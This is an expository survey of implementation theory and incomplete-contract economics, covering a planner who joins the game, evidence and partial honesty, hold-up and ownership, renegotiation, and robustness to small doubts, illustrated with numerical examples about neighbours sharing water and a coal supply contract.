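The planner in all these games writes the rules and then does nothing. Baliga and Sjöström let her send a message too. She doesn't know the state, but her preferences over outcomes do depend on it. She wants the car park if Ana's need is mild and the playground if it is strong. Maskin and Sjöström point out that even the utilitarian rule is ordinal if we count her preferences along with the members'.

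Suppose, for example, that the neighbours share 60 litres of water a day. Ben and Dan each get a utility equal to the square root of their litres. Ana does too when her need is mild, but she gets twice the square root when it is strong. Everyone always wants more water, so nobody's ranking depends on the state. The utilitarian optimum gives each of them 20 litres in the mild state, but 40 to Ana and 10 to each of the others in the strong state.

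In the game, each neighbour reports the state, names a division of the water and writes down a whole number. At the same time, the planner states how she believes the neighbours are playing, that is, which message each of them sends in each state. She also writes down a number. The rules are:

- If she says that they report truthfully and all three name the same state, they get the optimum for that state.
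- If she says that they report truthfully and one of them disagrees with the other two, the dissenter gets the division he or she named, but only if it would be no improvement for the dissenter in the state the others named. Otherwise the group gets the optimum for that state.
- In all other cases the highest number wins. If the planner wins, she gets the best division she can choose, given what her account of the neighbours' play and their actual messages together imply about the state. If a neighbour wins, that neighbour gets whatever he or she asked for.

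It is an equilibrium for the neighbours to tell the truth and for the planner to say that they do. The danger is *pooling*, in which the neighbours send the same messages in both states. Suppose they always say "mild". The planner is now a player, so in equilibrium she forecasts this correctly and learns nothing from their reports. If the two states are equally likely, she would rather give Ana about 32 litres and the others 14 each, and she can get this compromise by stating that the neighbours always say "mild" and writing down a high number. But once numbers decide the outcome, each neighbour wants all 60 litres and can write down a higher number still. No equilibrium is possible when numbers decide the outcome, so the neighbours cannot always say "mild" in equilibrium.

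In Maskin's game, a lie fails because some member's preferences give them a reason to object. Here the members have no such reason, and a lie fails because the planner is dissatisfied with an uninformed choice.

### When the planner is content with a compromise

The game fails if the planner's best uninformed choice is also the optimum in one of the states, as in the playground example. If the strong state has probability *p*, the expected total is 3 + 3*p* for the playground and 4 for the car park. When *p* is above one third, the planner's best uninformed choice is therefore the playground, which is also the optimum in the strong state. If the neighbours always say "strong", she gets the playground every time. She knows that they are not telling her anything, but she couldn't do better without information, so she has no reason to start a contest of numbers. When *p* is below one third,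 the same thing happens with the car park. Drawing lots doesn't help, because the expected total is never higher than that of the better option. By Baliga and Sjöström's condition, no game in which the planner plays can implement the utilitarian rule for the playground.

When a group can divide goods finely, such coincidences are rare but possible. Baliga and Sjöström give an example with three equally likely states, in which one member's utility is multiplied by 1, 2 or 3. The average multiplier is 2, so the best compromise is the optimum for the middle state, and the members can always report that state. Any small change in the probabilities moves the compromise away from that optimum. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a planner with a smooth welfare function, such as the utilitarian sum, succeeds for almost all prior beliefs, provided that the optimum gives every member some of every good.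 But if her beliefs are close to those for which she fails, the compromise is almost the same as the optimum for the middle state, and she has to start the contest of numbers for a very small improvement.

An egalitarian planner, who cares only about the worst-off member, has more trouble. She would give each neighbour 20 litres in the mild state. In the strong state she would give Ana only 6⅔ litres and the others 26⅔ each, because Ana gets more utility from each litre and so needs fewer to be as well off as they are. Between these two divisions, Ana is the worst off if her need is mild, and the others are if it is strong. An uninformed planner who moves some of Ana's water to the others therefore makes the worst-off member worse off in the mild state and better off in the strong state.

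If the probability of the strong state is at most two thirds, the loss is larger and she keeps the equal division, which is exactly right in the mild state. If the probability is at least four fifths, she chooses the division that is exactly right in the strong state. The game requires a choice between these two, which she makes only when the probability is between two thirds and four fifths. For a utilitarian planner with the same water to divide, any *p* strictly between 0 and 1 meets this requirement.

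Baliga and Sjöström assume that the planner knows how the neighbours will play, even though the planner doesn't know Ana's need. They know of no good reason to exempt the planner from an assumption that economists make about everyone else. All the players, including the planner, could meet beforehand to discuss their plans, though the neighbours might use the meeting to conspire against the planner. Baliga and Sjöström report that, when a group is dividing goods, allowing for such a conspiracy adds only the requirement that the division not be wasteful.

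The game still relies on the kind of number contest that Jackson criticised, and Baliga and Sjöström leave out equilibria in which players randomise. The planner also has to compare Ana's utility with Ben's herself. She learns from the game which state has occurred, but her preferences already include the judgement that the playground is then worth 6 on the same scale as Ben's 2.

### Threats the planner would not carry out

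Baliga and Sjöström's planner must follow the mechanism's rules. If a neighbour writes the highest number, that neighbour gets all the water and the other two get none. A utilitarian would consider this a bad outcome in every state. Maskin and Sjöström note that a planner with the choice would rather "tear up" the mechanism, and if the neighbours expect her to, the threat no longer prevents them from pooling.

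*The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player* (Baliga, Corchon and Sjöström, 1997) studies a planner who can't commit to any rules. The members send messages, and she then does whatever she thinks best. With three or more members, everyone telling the truth is still an equilibrium, because she can believe the majority if one member disagrees. But there is always another equilibrium, in which the messages mean nothing and she chooses her compromise.

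To remove it, Baliga and colleagues let a member make a speech, such as "the state is really strong, so please choose what is best for that state". The planner should believe the speech if the member would want to make it when it is true but not when it is false. In one of their examples, such speeches make it possible to implement a rule that Maskin's theorem excludes. In another, a rule that satisfies Maskin's condition cannot be implemented, because the only member with something to gain would make the same speech in both states.

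All the neighbours are in that position when they share water. Ana prefers the 40 litres of the strong state to the 32 of the compromise, even when her need is mild. Ben and Dan always prefer the 20 litres they would get in the mild state to the 14 they get under the compromise. The planner therefore has no reason to believe any of them. More generally, if two states differ only in the scale of the members' utilities, a member who would benefit from a speech in one state would also benefit from it in the other, so a utilitarian planner who cannot commit loses the advantage she gained by joining the game.

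### Evidence

The proof assumes that everyone can send any message in any state. If some messages are possible only in some states, the game itself changes with the state, and the proof no longer applies.

Suppose that when Ana's need is strong, and only then, she has a doctor's letter to confirm it. The planner can build the playground if Ana produces the letter and the car park otherwise. Ana produces it whenever she has it, because she wants the playground. The group gets the utilitarian optimum in both states without payments, and Ben and Dan don't need to know how strong her need is.

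Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Implementation with Evidence*, work out in general which rules evidence makes possible. Their model explicitly includes utilitarian rules and pairs of states in which everyone's preferences are the same. Nobody can force a member to hand over evidence, so members decide for themselves what to show. Suppose the planner wants to drop an outcome when the state changes, although it has fallen in nobody's ranking. Evidence allows this in two cases:

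- The evidence that members show along with the outcome in the old state no longer exists in the new one.
- Some member has evidence in the new state that did not exist in the old one, and the outcome the planner wants to drop is not that member's favourite.

The condition on the member's favourite is there because the holder of the evidence must have something to gain by showing it. It makes a big difference who holds the proof and what the proof shows:

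| | Ana holds it | Ben holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that exists only if the need is strong | Works | Fails |
| Proof that exists only if the need is mild | Fails | Works |

If Ana has a document that shows her need is mild, she will hide it, because the group builds the playground unless someone proves she doesn't need it. The planner can't treat the missing document as proof of a strong need, because she can also withhold it when her need is mild. Likewise, Ben will hide proof that her need is strong. The planner could overcome this by rewarding people for evidence that hurts their own case, but without money it has nothing better to offer Ana than the playground.

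The proof must also rule out all the alternatives at once. Suppose there is a medium state as well, in which the right choice is the garden, and everyone's rankings are the same in all three states. Suppose also that the garden is now Dan's favourite and that he holds the documents. In the medium state he has one document that rules out a mild need and another that rules out a strong one. In the mild state he has only the document that rules out a strong need, and in the strong state only the one that rules out a mild need. If he can show just one document in the medium state, he could show the same document in one of the other states to get the garden, so the planner cannot implement the rule.

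If he can show both documents together, the planner can build the garden only when he does. He will show both in the medium state because he wants the garden. In the other two states he has a single document, and he has no reason to hide it if hiding it would lead the planner to build the option he likes least. The same documents would not work if Ana held them, because in the medium state she would show only the one that rules out a mild need, and the planner would build her the playground.

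Kartik and Tercieux also allow evidence that is only costly, such as a signal that takes effort to send, but they require that nobody bear such costs in equilibrium. This excludes some natural schemes. For example, the planner could agree to build the playground if Ana sits through four hours of meetings, which lower her utility by 1 per hour. She would attend if the playground is worth 6 to her but not if it is worth 3, so her attendance would reveal how strong her need is. But she would then have only 2 units left, and the car park would have given the group 4. Any scheme of this kind must lower her utility by at least 3 to deter her when her need is mild, which leaves the group with at most 3 when her need is strong.

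Ben-Porath and Lipman, in *Implementation with partial provability* (2012), combine evidence with payments that nobody makes in equilibrium. The planner then needs little information about members' preferences or beliefs, and members need to know little about one another's preferences. The results still hold if members can forge evidence, as long as forgery costs them something.

A letter can show that Ana has a medical condition, but not that the condition makes the playground worth more to her than the car park is worth to Ben and Dan together. The planner makes that judgement when deciding what the letter entitles Ana to.

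### A slight preference for honesty

A planner can also do without documents if some members dislike lying, even very weakly. Savva and colleagues call people *partially honest* if they deceive the planner only when the truth would conflict with their own interests. Hitoshi Matsushima studied such people in 2008, and Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen did so in 2012. Kartik and Tercieux treat a preference for honesty as a kind of evidence, because the sender slightly dislikes making a false report but not a true one. They find that every rule then satisfies their monotonicity condition, even if only one member in each state is slightly honest and the states are otherwise identical.

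*Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) gives a short game that works when preferences over outcomes are the same in every state. In a version for the neighbours, Ana and Dan report Ana's need at the same time. The planner builds whatever is right for the state Ana reports, and Ana pays a fine of 4 if Dan's report differs from hers. Suppose that in the mild state the playground is worth 3 to Ana and a unit of money is worth 1, and that both are worth twice as much in the strong state. She is willing to pay 3 for the playground in both states, so no game that relies on payments alone can distinguish them.

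| Ana's payoff in the mild state | Dan says "mild" | Dan says "strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says "mild" | 0 | −4 |
| Ana says "strong" | −1 | 3 |

Dan's report affects neither what the group builds nor his own money, so he has nothing to gain by lying, and a slight preference for honesty is enough to make him tell the truth. Ana can work this out, so she tells the truth too, and nobody pays a fine. The prediction requires only two steps of reasoning, and the game also works for groups of two.

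The general version needs a *separable punishment*. For each outcome the rule might choose, there must be a substitute that Dan likes exactly as much, and that Ana likes less than any outcome the rule would choose in the true state. Adding a fine on Ana creates such a substitute. Without money, the playground and the car park offer none, since any change in the odds that hurts Ana also benefits Dan. Kartik and Tercieux's own theorem doesn't apply to the playground either, because it requires that, whatever the outcome, at least two members would prefer something else, and the car park is the favourite of both Ben and Dan. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some other game might still work.

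If a fourth neighbour, Eve, knows how strong Ana's need is and doesn't care what the group builds, the group can delegate the utilitarian choice to her, and the planner needs no fines. A slight preference for honesty will make her report the state truthfully. In the game with a fine, Dan does care what the group builds, but the rules prevent his report from affecting it.

This works only if Ana and Dan report at the same time. If Dan goes first in the strong state, he can say "mild", and Ana will follow him to avoid the fine. He then gets a car park worth 2 to him, which outweighs a slight dislike of lying.

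Dan's honesty must also be stronger than any other slight motive he has. Suppose Ana's need is mild, but Dan expects her to say "strong" and would rather save her from the fine than tell the truth. He will then say "strong" too, which creates an equilibrium in which the group builds the playground.

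## 1986 to 1999: contracts on what a court cannot verify

When two firms sign a contract, they write the rules themselves and a court only enforces them. The firms know the state, as the neighbours do, but the court, like the planner, doesn't.

Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), uses the example of a power plant and a coal mine. Suppose Petra owns the plant, Max owns the mine next door, and they sign a long-term coal contract. The coal has to be pure, but they can't foresee which impurity will matter. Ten years later it turns out to be ash. Low-ash coal costs Max 4 more to mine than high-ash coal and is worth 10 more to Petra. Low-ash coal is therefore better by 6 in total, but the contract allows Max to deliver either kind.

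They could have agreed that Max must supply whatever coal gives the two of them the greatest total benefit. But if he delivers high-ash coal and tells a judge that cleaner coal would have cost him 12 more, Petra can deny it but not prove him wrong. Economists call facts of this kind *observable but not verifiable*, meaning that both parties know them but neither can prove them in court. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) lists the theories that rest on the assumption that such facts exist, including theories of the boundaries of firms, privatisation, shareholders' voting rights and patterns of international trade.

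*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) identifies three reasons in the literature for incomplete contracts: some facts may be unverifiable, the parties may be unable to foresee or describe what will matter, and writing down everything they can foresee may cost too much.

### Hold-up

Petra and Max can still bargain once the problem appears. Both know the numbers, so they will agree on low-ash coal. If they split the gain of 6 equally, Petra pays Max 7 extra and each is 3 better off. This bargain gets them the right coal, but expecting it affects what Petra does beforehand.

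Suppose that before any coal arrives, she can spend 7 on a boiler designed for this mine. The boiler raises the value of low-ash coal to her from 10 to 20 and does not change the value of high-ash coal.

| | Gain from low-ash coal | Petra's half | Petra's half minus the boiler | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boiler | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Special boiler | 16 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The special boiler adds 10 to the total and costs 7, so the two of them would be better off with it. But Petra would pay the whole 7 and get only half of the 10, so she doesn't buy it. Economists call this the *hold-up* problem.

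If a court could check the design of the boiler, Max and Petra could write it into the contract. Max would gain 5 from it and Petra would lose 2, so he could pay her 3 in advance to install it. The theory therefore applies only to investments that a court cannot check, or cannot check cheaply.

### Giving one side the right to decide

In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Hart proposed that parties who can't write down the best choice can still write down who will choose. They called the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open the *residual control right*, and they argued that owning an asset means having this right over it. If Petra buys the mine, she can order low-ash coal without paying Max to agree. She then keeps the whole return on the boiler, so she installs it.

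But if Petra owns the mine, Max has less reason to improve it. Suppose he could find a way of running the mine that saves 6 on any kind of coal, and that finding it takes effort worth 4 to him. If he owns the mine, he keeps the whole 6, so he makes the effort. If he works for Petra, he needs her permission to change anything, and she can demand half of the saving. He would get only 3, so he doesn't make the effort.

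| | Special boiler | Max's idea | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max controls the mine | No | Yes | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Petra controls the mine | Yes | No | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| An enforceable promise to maximise the total | Yes | Yes | 9 + 2 = 11 |

Here Petra should own the mine, because she would gain 6 from control and Max would lose 5, so they can agree on a price. Delegating to her still leaves them 2 worse off than a promise they could enforce. If Max's idea saved 9 and took effort worth 5, he should keep the mine, since the total would then be 10 under his control and 9 under hers. Petra and Max always end up with the right coal, whoever owns the mine, but they lose the benefit of an investment that one of them never makes, whereas Ana's decisions for the neighbours sometimes led the group to build the wrong thing.

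Control over the mine also doesn't help Petra much if only Max can run it. He could then demand a huge pay rise for producing low-ash coal. Owning the mine strengthens her position because she can usually replace him.

In 1997, Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the same reasoning to prisons. Governments' contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene and health care in some detail, but they can't fully specify the quality of the guards or their use of force. A private operator can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unskilled guards. A public warden can't do this without permission, but also has less reason to look for useful savings. Hart and his colleagues concluded that the case for private operation is weak in maximum-security prisons, where preventing violence matters most, and may be stronger in halfway houses.

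The final decision can also be wrong if one party has no money. Suppose an investor and a founder disagree about whether to close a company. Closing it would bring the investor 10, but the founder would lose a job worth 15 to her beyond her pay. If the investor has control, he closes the company, because the founder can't afford to pay him to keep it open. If the founder has control, she may run it for her own satisfaction, so he may never invest.

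In a 1992 model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, the solution is often to let control depend on how the company is doing. The investor takes over in bad times, when profits are at greater risk than the founder's satisfaction. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found such terms in venture capital contracts, where investors may gain control of the board if earnings fall below a set level. A court can verify earnings, but not the founder's satisfaction.

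### Replacing ownership with a message game

Hart raises an objection to his own theory. If the problem is that Max can bargain for half the gain, the contract could instead give Petra the right to make a single final offer, as Ana did with her neighbours. Max would keep the mine and his idea, and Petra would pay him barely more than 4 for low-ash coal. So she would install the boiler, and the total would be 11.

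This arrangement depends on Max's idea being useful for any coal. If the idea lowered only the cost of low-ash coal, Petra would reduce her offer by the same amount and he would get nothing for his effort. Ownership helps him only to the extent that the idea also makes it cheaper to supply other customers. To give him the full return, they would need a price that depends on his true cost, which no court can verify.

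Maskin and Tirole argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the parties can make the price depend on values and costs that a court cannot verify. Their contract can include a game with stages and fines, like those Moore and Repullo designed, that can make them reveal their values and costs. The court only has to enforce the rules of the game.

Maskin and Tirole also argue that the parties needn't describe the future in advance. In their example, a buyer will need one particular good that nobody can yet describe, but she knows it will be worth 10 to her. The contract can require the seller to offer some good when the time comes, and let the buyer either take it for a price just under 10 or refuse it and pay nothing. The seller then has a strong incentive to produce the right good. The parties can divide the gain however they like with a payment at the start.

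The general version works the same way. Petra and Max can't foresee ash, but they may be able to foresee that some option will be worth 20 to her and cost him 4. They write those numbers into a contract. Once the facts are known, one of them matches the numbers to kinds of coal, and the other may challenge the match. A court can check whether a kind of coal is available, and choices backed by fines test any claims about values and costs.

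The parties can usually avoid this paperwork. Maskin and Tirole add an opening stage in which one party proposes a single action and a price, and the other either accepts or pays a small fee to start the full game. Both know how the full game would end, so the first party will propose terms that the second accepts.

Petra and Max can thus enforce their clause about the greatest total benefit. If they fix an extra price of 5 for whatever coal is best, Petra gains 20 − 5 − 7 = 8 with the special boiler and 10 − 5 = 5 without it, so she installs it. Max gains 1 on the coal and 2 on his idea, and their total gain is 11.

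A fixed price is enough here because each investment benefits the person who makes it. Maskin deals with the harder case in which each party's investment benefits the other. The seller can do work worth $e_1$ that raises the buyer's value *v*, and the buyer can do work worth $e_2$ that lowers the seller's cost *c*. The message game reveals *v* and *c*, and the price is

$$p = v + c + k,$$

where *k* is a constant. The seller then ends up with $p - c - e_1 = v + k - e_1$, and the buyer with $v - p - e_2 = -c - k - e_2$. The seller therefore gets the whole increase in value and the buyer gets the whole reduction in cost, so both invest the right amount.

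Suppose a seller has a good with no production cost, and work that costs her 3 would raise its value to the buyer from 10 to 14. If they bargain afterwards and split the gain equally, the work would raise the price from 5 to 7, so she doesn't do it. With *k* = −5, the work would raise the price from 5 to 9, so she does it. The buyer then gets 5 whether or not she does the work.

Maskin and Tirole call their result the irrelevance theorem, because the parties do as well as if they could describe everything in advance. It was a serious challenge to the theory of ownership, because if Petra and Max could sign such a contract, nobody would need to buy the mine.

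### When the parties can change the contract

The parties can, however, agree to ignore their own rules. For example, the buyer may accept the good for just under 10 or refuse it. If she refuses, the seller is left with a good that nobody else wants and will probably accept a new offer of 5, so the buyer always refuses. Hart and John Moore had concluded in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) that the parties' freedom to cancel a contract and negotiate a new one severely limits what the original can achieve.

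Maskin and Sjostrom illustrate the general problem with an example that Maskin and Moore published in 1999. It has two agents, three outcomes and two states. The table gives each agent's ranking from best to worst.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | *a*, *c*, *b* | *c*, *a*, *b* | *a* |
| State 2 | *a*, *c*, *b* | *b*, *a*, *c* | *b* |

If nobody can renegotiate, agent 2 can choose between *a* and *b*. He prefers *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2, so he always makes the right choice.

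But suppose he chooses *b* in state 1. Both agents like *a* and *c* better than *b*, so they will agree to replace it. If they would replace it with *a*, his choice does no harm. If they would replace it with *c*, agent 2 will choose *b* on purpose to get *c*, his favourite.

In that case no other game works either. Any game that implements the rule must have an equilibrium pair of messages that gives *a* in state 1. If agent 1 sends his message from that pair, every message agent 2 could send must also give *a*. Otherwise agent 2 could send one that gives *b*, which would turn into *c* in state 1, and he prefers *c* to *a*. Agent 1 therefore has a message that guarantees *a*. In state 2 he prefers *a* to *b*, so he would send that message, and *b* can't be an equilibrium outcome.

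Whether a contract works can therefore depend on how the parties would bargain if it produced a bad outcome. Courts and contract writers may know little about this.

### Two parties with a fixed total

Renegotiation weakens a mechanism most when the two parties can pay each other and neither minds risk. Whatever outcome the mechanism prescribes, they will always agree to replace it with the one that has the largest total payoff and divide that total between them. Any loss to one is then a gain to the other, so the mechanism can't punish both. With only two people it often has to, because a judge who hears conflicting reports can't tell who is lying.

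Take the seller whose work raises the value of the good from 10 to 14, and the prices of 5 and 9 that would give her a reason to do it. Suppose the buyer acts as if the value were 10 while the seller acts as if it were 14. There are two cases to deter:

- If the value is really 14, the buyer is lying. He should get no more than the 5 he would get by telling the truth. The total is 14, so the seller must get at least 9.
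- If the value is really 10, the seller is lying. She should get no more than the 5 she would get by telling the truth.

So the same pair of messages must leave the seller at least 4 better off when the value is 14 than when it is 10. Whatever outcome those messages lead to, it consists of a payment *p* and a probability *q* that the buyer gets the good. If he doesn't get it, they will negotiate a sale and split its value *v*, so the seller expects

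$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)\,v.$$

When *v* rises from 10 to 14, this rises by at most 2. No contract between these two can reward the seller with more than 2 for work that costs her 3, and she could get 2 without a contract. Adding stages or ruling out foolish messages doesn't help. As Maskin and Sjostrom explain, in a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs, so excluding some of them gains nothing.

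Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later put this limit in a general form. Let the state θ vary smoothly from a lowest value $\theta_0$, and let $v_i(b,\theta)$ be what party *i* ends up with, apart from payments, when the contract prescribes *b* and the parties renegotiate. Under any contract that works, there must be some option *b*(*t*) for each state *t* such that party *i*'s payoff $U_i$ satisfies

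$$U_i(\theta) = U_i(\theta_0) + \int_{\theta_0}^{\theta} \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial t}\bigl(b(t),t\bigr)\,dt.$$

A party's payoff therefore cannot rise faster with the state than it would if the parties bargained from some option the contract can prescribe. The seller's payoff can rise at a rate of at most one half.

Petra's boiler is an easier case only if the contract can identify the right coal. A fixed price would then be enough, because the boiler raises her own payoff. If Max has the right to name the coal, he will name the cheapest, and they will bargain as if there were no contract. If Petra has it, she may name some extremely pure coal that would cost Max far more to supply, and then ask him to pay her to accept low-ash coal instead. She gains from this threat whichever boiler she has. The special boiler still adds 10 to what they gain by settling, and she still gets only 5 of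 it.

Segal's *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999) models parties who cannot commit not to renegotiate and who face many possible trades, only one of which will turn out to be worthwhile. As the number of possible trades grows, the outcome of even the best message-based contract approaches the outcome of having no contract for the trade. Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) responds directly to Maskin and Tirole with a model that gives incomplete contracts the rigorous basis they had lacked.

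### Making a punishment hold

These replies depend on three assumptions, which Hart sets out himself. Both parties are indifferent to risk, they can't involve a third party, and they can always renegotiate at the end. Each assumption has prompted a way around the problem.

A third party helps because the buyer and the seller can both pay fines to them. If the two disagree and each owes a friend 10, the buyer's loss is no longer the seller's gain. The friend doesn't need to know what the good is worth and only has to be willing to take the money. The fines aren't wasted, so no new agreement could make all three better off. Sjöström proved in 1999 that when three or more people divide goods, a mechanism can implement any efficient ordinal rule that gives everyone something, even if they can renegotiate. The result assumes that nobody sends dominated messages, but the planner doesn't need to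 know how the group would bargain.

The contract still requires that the buyer and seller be unable to keep the fine from the friend. Maskin points out that they would rather split a fine than pay it to an outsider. If they could do so, a buyer who had lied could defeat a truthful challenge by making the choice an honest buyer would make in the test, then take a share of the seller's fine. One of the parties might also make a secret deal with the friend. Hart doubts that this would work, because the contract could prohibit such deals and no court would then enforce them. Sjöström's mechanism withstands collusion as long as people can't make binding side agreements in advance.

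Without a third party, the buyer and seller can use a gamble as a fine. Suppose a seller whose challenge fails must toss a coin, and either pays the buyer 1,000 or receives 1,000 from him. A seller who dislikes risk would hate this, but a buyer who is indifferent to risk gains nothing from it on average, so he has no reason to make a truthful challenge fail. The two would want to cancel the gamble if they had the chance, so Maskin suggests a computer that tosses the coin at the moment the challenge fails. If the seller's challenge is truthful, she expects it to succeed and has no reason to cancel the gamble beforehand. If it is false, she will want to cancel, but the buyer will charge her heavily for agreeing.

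With this device, Maskin and Tirole's result holds even when the parties can renegotiate, if both dislike risk at least a little and can pay large sums. Hart suggested that a party might insure against the gamble with an outsider. Maskin and Tirole replied that the parties could keep the details of the coin toss to themselves.

Maskin and Tirole also questioned whether rational people would leave themselves free to renegotiate. The parties could register their contract publicly and play the game in front of an arbitrator. They could also agree that if they sign a second contract, whoever reveals it first can collect a large penalty from the other. Each would then have a reason to reveal the second contract, so neither would sign one. Hart objected that they might get around this by trading through a middleman, since a contract with the middleman would not be a second contract between them.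 Maskin and Tirole answered that the original contract could also ban such trades after someone has broken the rules.

By the end of this exchange, message games were useless in Hart's model but solved the problem in Maskin and Tirole's. Both models are sound, but they differ in their assumptions about what people can commit to and how people feel about risk. Hart admits that his three assumptions are strong and that he is not comfortable with them. His better argument is that, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of no contract that used such a game, and he did not think one could blame judges for that indefinitely. Hart concludes that people are not fully rational, and he has since built a different theory on that idea.

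Maskin and Tirole do not claim that real contracts look like theirs. They argue that if people can work out the future payoffs from a boiler, as theories of ownership assume, they can also work out a message game, so an inability to describe the future doesn't by itself explain why one buys the other's mine. Maskin adds that familiar arrangements such as auctions and options often rely on a similar logic.

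### Costs already spent

Even Maskin and Tirole's games can't recover some facts. Suppose a worker makes a widget of high or low quality. If he works hard, which costs him 2, the widget is high quality 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if he doesn't. Hard work also turns the widget blue and laziness turns it red, but nobody cares about the colour.

If the parties foresee the colours, they can agree on a fixed wage for a blue widget and nothing for a red one. The worker then works hard and bears no risk. If they don't foresee the colours, no game can recover the information afterwards, because both parties want the same things whether the widget is blue or red, and so any game has the same equilibria in both cases. They have to pay a bonus for high quality instead. Working hard raises the worker's expected pay by 40 per cent of the bonus, so the bonus must be at least 5 to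 make hard work worthwhile. Even if he works hard, he loses it one time in five through bad luck.

The irrelevance theorem therefore excludes cases in which something that no longer affects anyone's payoffs reveals what a party did earlier. Maskin and Tirole say that almost none of the incomplete-contract models they knew had this feature.

Money that someone has already spent raises the same difficulty. Suppose that getting a good ready costs the seller 2 or 6, depending on luck, and that the good is worth 14 to the buyer either way. They would like to share the gain equally, so the price should be 8 if the cost is 2 and 10 if it is 6. Once the seller has spent the money, she wants the highest price she can get, and the buyer wants the lowest. Neither the strength nor the direction of their preferences depends on what she spent. Any game between them therefore gives the same price in both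 cases, even with fines and a third party, just as it did for Ana, Ben and Dan when Ana's need changed only the scale of her utilities.

A judge, though, may care about what the seller spent. Baliga and Sjöström suggest three reasons: fairness, risk sharing, and that the parties themselves would have wanted the price to depend on this spending. On one view of the law, a judge should try to give the parties the terms they would have agreed on if they could have written a complete contract. Baliga and Sjöström cite the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who compared judges to theatergoers who enjoy supporting the hero although they gain nothing by it.

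Such a judge prefers a price of 8 in the cheap case and 10 in the expensive one. If she takes part in the game, like the planner who joined the neighbours, then one player's preferences differ between the cases even though the parties' do not. Without information she might settle on 9, which is wrong in both cases, so she has a reason to reject uninformative reports. Baliga and Sjöström's theorem is for three or more informed people, so for a buyer and a seller they say only that the judge may reach the efficient outcome. She must also stick to the rules of the game after hearing the reports.

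If receipts exist, using them would be simpler, and they would work like Ana's doctor's letter. But if the cost depends on the seller's choices instead of luck, a price that rises by half of what she spends gives her less reason to keep her costs low.

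## Since 2003: small doubts and laboratory tests

A planner can carry out almost any rule by using games with several stages or games in which nobody sends a dominated message. Both depend on the members knowing the state and expecting one another to act on it. Since 2003, theorists have worked out what happens when members are only nearly sure of the state, and experimenters have tested whether people make the predicted choices.

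### Doubt and dominated messages

Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, which a journal published in 2003, studied games that rely on people avoiding dominated messages. We can restate their example with Alice and Bob, who again have to agree on a fuel. Bob always ranks gas first, then oil, then coal. Alice always ranks oil first, but she prefers coal to gas in state 1 and gas to coal in state 2. The rule calls for oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. It violates monotonicity, because oil falls in nobody's ranking between the two states. The game is:

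| | Alice: Left | Alice: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob: Top | oil | oil |
| Bob: Bottom | coal | gas |

In state 1, the only equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives oil. In state 2, Bottom and Right is an equilibrium that gives gas, as it should. Top and Left is still an equilibrium, but Left is now dominated, because the only difference it can make compared with Right is to give Alice coal instead of gas. If she never sends a dominated message, the game gives the right outcome in both states.

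Now suppose that in state 2 Alice thinks there is a tiny chance that the state is 1, while Bob knows which it is. Left would then be better for her than Right if Bob played Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2. Bob does not need to have this plan, because a message is dominated only if no behaviour by the others could make it the better choice. Left is therefore no longer dominated, however small her doubt is. Top and Left passes the test again, and the pair may get oil when they should have gas.

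Chung and Ely prove that every game of this kind has the same weakness if the rule is not monotonic. They assume that members are never indifferent between outcomes, except about matters that affect only other people. By Maskin's argument, if an outcome falls in nobody's ranking when the state changes, the messages that produced it in the old state are still a Nash equilibrium in the new one. The planner can rule out that equilibrium only because somebody's message has become dominated, and the message is no longer dominated if that member even slightly suspects that the old state still holds. With such doubts, planners can no longer implement plurality rule or most of the other rules that excluding dominated messages had made possible.

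In this example Alice has to be unsure of her own ranking. Chung and Ely show that if everyone is certain of their own preferences and has doubts only about other people's, a dominated message stays dominated. Assuming such certainty is reasonable when people divide goods they know well, but less reasonable when a buyer relies on the seller to know how good a machine is. Chung and Ely give the example of an employer whose future profit depends on how hard a worker has tried. The worker probably knows slightly more about that profit than the employer does, and the size of the profit affects how willing the employer is to take risks.

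### Doubt and challenges

Aghion and colleagues asked the same question about games with stages. They used Hart and Moore's scheme, in which the buyer reports that he values the good at 10 or 14 and pays that amount. If the seller challenges the report, the buyer instead pays a fine of 9 and then chooses between buying the good at 6 and an even chance of getting it for nothing. A buyer who values the good at 14 but reports 10 gains 4 if unchallenged and loses 1 if challenged.

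Suppose the buyer knows the value, which is equally likely to be 10 or 14. The seller's impression of it is right 99 per cent of the time. If buyers were always honest, a seller who believed the value was 14 and heard "10" would conclude that she was mistaken. She would not challenge, because a failed challenge leaves her with −4 instead of 10. But a buyer who expected this would lie. So there is no equilibrium in which the buyer is always honest, even though the seller's doubt is small.

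This alone does little damage. There is still an equilibrium in which a buyer with a value of 14 lies roughly 3 per cent of the time, and a seller who suspects a lie challenges about four times in five. Aghion and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out such equilibria, in which people randomise and the price is nearly always right.

The more serious problem appears when the buyer is also unsure. Suppose that each of them has an impression of the value, and that if the two impressions differ, the lower one is almost certainly correct. Then there is an equilibrium in which:

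- the buyer says "10" whatever he believes,
- the seller never challenges him, and
- he would refuse to buy at 6 if she did.

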